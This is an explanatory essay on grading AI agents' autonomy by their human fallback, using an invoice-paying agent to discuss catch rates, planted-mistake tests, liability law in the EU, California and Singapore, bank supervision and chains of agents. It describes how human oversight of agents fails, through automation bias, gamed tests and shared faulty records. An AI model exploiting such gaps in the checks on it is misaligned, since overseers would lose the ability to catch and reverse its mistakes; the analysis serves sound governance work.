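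Testing would cover the whole arrangement, not just the agent. Twenty planted mistakes would usually be enough to tell the two clerks apart, since the careful one should catch about 18 and the careless one about six. Telling a 90 per cent catch rate from an 80 per cent one would take roughly 200 planted mistakes for each clerk, four times as many as the agent makes in a month.

The test should also include bad conditions. Hsu and colleagues list outdated data, failed connections and late responses from the person taking over. They recommend repeated runs, because an agent may respond differently to the same task. They also recommend minimum results that a good average cannot offset. One such minimum could be never paying the same invoice twice.

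An agent's level would depend partly on staffing. If the only trained approver is on holiday, the company no longer has the fallback it tested. At night, it can pay someone to stay awake, hold the payments until morning or rely on an automatic fallback.

Contracts would have to deal with changes that an accuracy test can miss. Suppose that after the vendor updates the model, the agent makes as many mistakes as before but flags only 30 per cent of them instead of 60. The monthly loss rises from $46,000 to $73,000, more than the loss with the careless clerk. A customer that agrees to be the fallback should insist on notice before updates, access to complete logs and a working way to stop or recall payments. The vendor could ask the customer to promise a response time.

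An insurer that sees only the agent's accuracy would charge the same premium for both clerks, although their expected losses differ by $60,000 a month. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. That growth rate doesn't show how many of the lawsuits involved agents or what the agents' mistakes cost.

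An incident report would record who the assigned fallback was, when the failure began, when somebody noticed it, when they acted and what they could reverse. A standard report on the Medicare breach would have included those times from the start. Companies should also record mistakes that the fallback caught in time, because without them nobody can calculate a catch rate from real operations.

### What the law requires so far

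The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but, as Hsu and colleagues point out, has no scale of autonomy. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that overseers can interrupt them and bring them to a safe state, and can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system's output. An effective fallback needs these abilities, but the Act doesn't set a catch rate.

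The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will cover only some agents, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not those that pay suppliers.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and in June only about a third of them had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December, a date that lawmakers recently corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

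Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and the law blog Inside Privacy notes that products now include AI and other software. Companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A vendor could therefore name its customer as the fallback and still have to compensate a person injured by its defective agent. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so the company whose agent paid the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

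Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AGORA's text of *California AB 316* defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy, so a company cannot escape the rule by giving its agent a higher autonomy level. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

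Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The vendor of the invoice agent could argue that the clerk should have caught the mistake. Her tested catch rate would then matter in court. A low rate could count against her employer if the employer knew about it and did nothing, or against the vendor if its approval screen hid the supplier's details.

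Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that the guidance recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and access to tools, and checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. The law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, so an organisation does not break the law by ignoring it.

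A checkpoint assigns someone as the fallback, but that approver may still trust the agent too readily. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework's 20 May 2026 update added practices for dealing with this automation bias, and for systems that combine several agents or use agents from other companies.

In April 2026, US federal bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national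 banks, the regulators promised that month to ask for information about banks' use of agents.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives bank examiners a framework that does cover agents ("super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI). It lets examiners classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

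The framework comes close to the idea of an effective fallback when it describes human monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the monitor needs "authority and practical ability to intervene". For riskier uses, banks may also document and test how they detect, contain and recover from failures. The law firm notes, however, that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. An examiner could ask how many mistakes the invoice clerk catches, but a bank that had never measured this would not have broken any rule.

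State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Blame and self-chosen labels

Naming a person as the fallback can turn them into what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails. A tested catch rate offers some protection. If the clerk caught only 30 per cent of planted mistakes last month and her employer did nothing, the employer can hardly claim it relied on her in good faith. But a good result could be used against her, because after catching 90 per cent in a test she may have to explain why she missed a particular payment. At that rate, she would miss about five of the agent's 50 mistakes every month, and a fair employer would accept those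 misses as part of the arrangement it chose.

The level should therefore assign the job of recovery without deciding who pays. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing liability law can handle agents with some targeted changes, and that it must account for how much control each party has. A clerk with one minute per invoice has much less control than the manager who set her workload.

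Companies could also choose whichever label suits them, as Tesla did when it kept a capable system at Level 2. With agents, employers may be tempted to overstate the level instead, because they save wages by declaring that the software is its own fallback. A required test makes both kinds of mislabelling harder, but a company could make the test easy by planting obvious mistakes or testing its clerks only when they are fresh. An independent assessor could choose the mistakes and the time of the test instead, but that would cost more, and small companies might avoid it unless a customer, insurer or regulator insisted.

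### Severity and dangerous capabilities

A fallback level does not show how bad a failure could be. Suppose one agent pays $2,000 invoices and another buys office buildings, and each has an approver who catches 90 per cent of its mistakes. A single mistake that gets past the second agent's approver could cost more than the first agent loses in years.

This objection defeats any scale based on the fallback alone. Hsu and colleagues accept it and add six further descriptions to each of their tiers: how sensitive the data is, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, the effect on customers and markets, whether the agent's set of tools is fixed, who is accountable, and how many people a failure could affect.

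Some safety decisions depend on capability instead. An AI developer may need to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The user is then the source of the danger, so nobody would expect them to be the fallback. They might also steal the model and remove its safeguards. The developer therefore has to measure what the model can do at its most dangerous before anyone decides how to deploy it.

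Ordinary deployments need capability measures as well, because the agent's error rate determines how much work the fallback has. An agent that got 20 per cent of invoices wrong would make 2,000 mistakes a month, and even the careful clerk would miss about 200 of them.

### Harms that nobody can reverse or notice

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential file once a stranger has read it. Only a check before the action, or a limit on what the agent can access, prevents this kind of harm.

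A level can still be useful here if it can indicate that there is no fallback. Hsu and colleagues use their "unprofiled" status for deployments whose fallback nobody has specified, but a company might specify everything and find that no recovery is possible. It would then have to decide whether to block the action, require approval beforehand or accept the risk. Bainbridge advised against building an industrial plant at all in the most serious cases.

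Other harms are hard to notice because no single event looks like a failure. For example, an agent that screens job applications might wrongly mark down good candidates from one region. Each rejection would look normal, and the candidates may not know an agent was involved. Herbosch gives the related example of a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is part of their treatment. Such people cannot be the fallback because they don't know there is anything to catch. The employer could instead compare the agent's decisions across large groups of candidates, although this might reveal the problem only after months of unfair rejections.

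### Chains of agents

When agents pass work to one another, each may have a different fallback. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can do something none could do alone.

Three fallbacks may be no safer than one. If three reviewers each catch half of all mistakes and miss them independently, about one mistake in eight gets through. If they all check payments against the same wrong supplier record, half the mistakes could still get through. Shared platforms have a similar problem, because one faulty tool can affect every agent that uses it without showing up in any single agent's profile.

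A company can name a fallback for the whole chain as well as for each agent, and test the chain as one system. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording which agents may delegate work to which others, and limiting how far a failure can spread. These measures are practical when one company controls all the agents.

Levels defined by the fallback are harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies. A buyer's agent may order goods from a seller's agent, which then asks a bank's agent to collect the money. If the order was a mistake, the buyer's accountant cannot stop the bank's agent, and the bank's staff may not know anything is wrong. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. Faster automatic checks could help, but the companies would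 still have to agree in advance who can halt a transaction and who must reverse it.

### Are three kinds of fallback enough?

SAE's levels and the finance tiers both use three values for the fallback: a person throughout, a person on request, or the system. Three values are too few to describe how well a fallback works. In the invoice example, the careful and careless clerks both count as a person throughout, although one arrangement loses seven times as much as the other.

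More levels would not solve this, because the two clerks have the same role and differ only in how well they perform it. It makes more sense to keep the three values and also measure the catch rate, the response time and the hours covered. The values remain useful because they determine whether to test approvals, handovers or the safe state.

Like the finance profiles, these measurements would need an expiry date and a list of changes that require a new test.

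### Three ways to define a level

In the formula from the invoice example, the loss depends on the number of invoices, the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of a mistake. The last three correspond roughly to the agent's capability, its fallback and the size of the payments it has permission to make. Each approach to defining levels would leave out at least one of these three.

| Option | How it would classify the four arrangements | Main weakness | Where it is useful |
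| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability alone | All at the same level | Leaves out who recovers from a mistake | Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release |
| Fallback alone | Both clerks who approve everything at the same level, the other two separately | Leaves out how often the agent fails and how much harm it can do | Telling staff what their job is |
| Fallback as one of several stated properties | All separately, if the company states the tested catch rate | Takes more work to produce and compare | Deciding whether and how to deploy an agent |

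The third option is best for a company deciding whether to let an agent pay its bills, because a change in any one of the properties can turn an acceptable arrangement into a bad one. It also separates properties that change for different reasons. A vendor can reduce the error rate with a new model, while only the customer can hire another clerk or lower the payment limit.

The main practical problem is that people want a single number. SAE already asks companies to give a driving feature's level together with its operational design domain, but suppliers still advertised "Level 2-plus". Companies may shorten a careful description of an agent in the same way.

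Expected loss combines all the properties into a single number, but it can hide rare disasters. An agent that loses $10,000 every month through small mistakes has the same expected loss as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $10 million. A company might easily survive the first and go bankrupt from the second. Hsu and colleagues similarly keep their test results separate instead of combining them into one score.

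A small company could start with four lines: the agent's error rate last month, the largest payment it can make, who is on duty and when, and how many planted mistakes the people on duty caught in the latest test. For the overnight invoice agent, the third line would show that nobody is on duty between six in the evening and nine in the morning.
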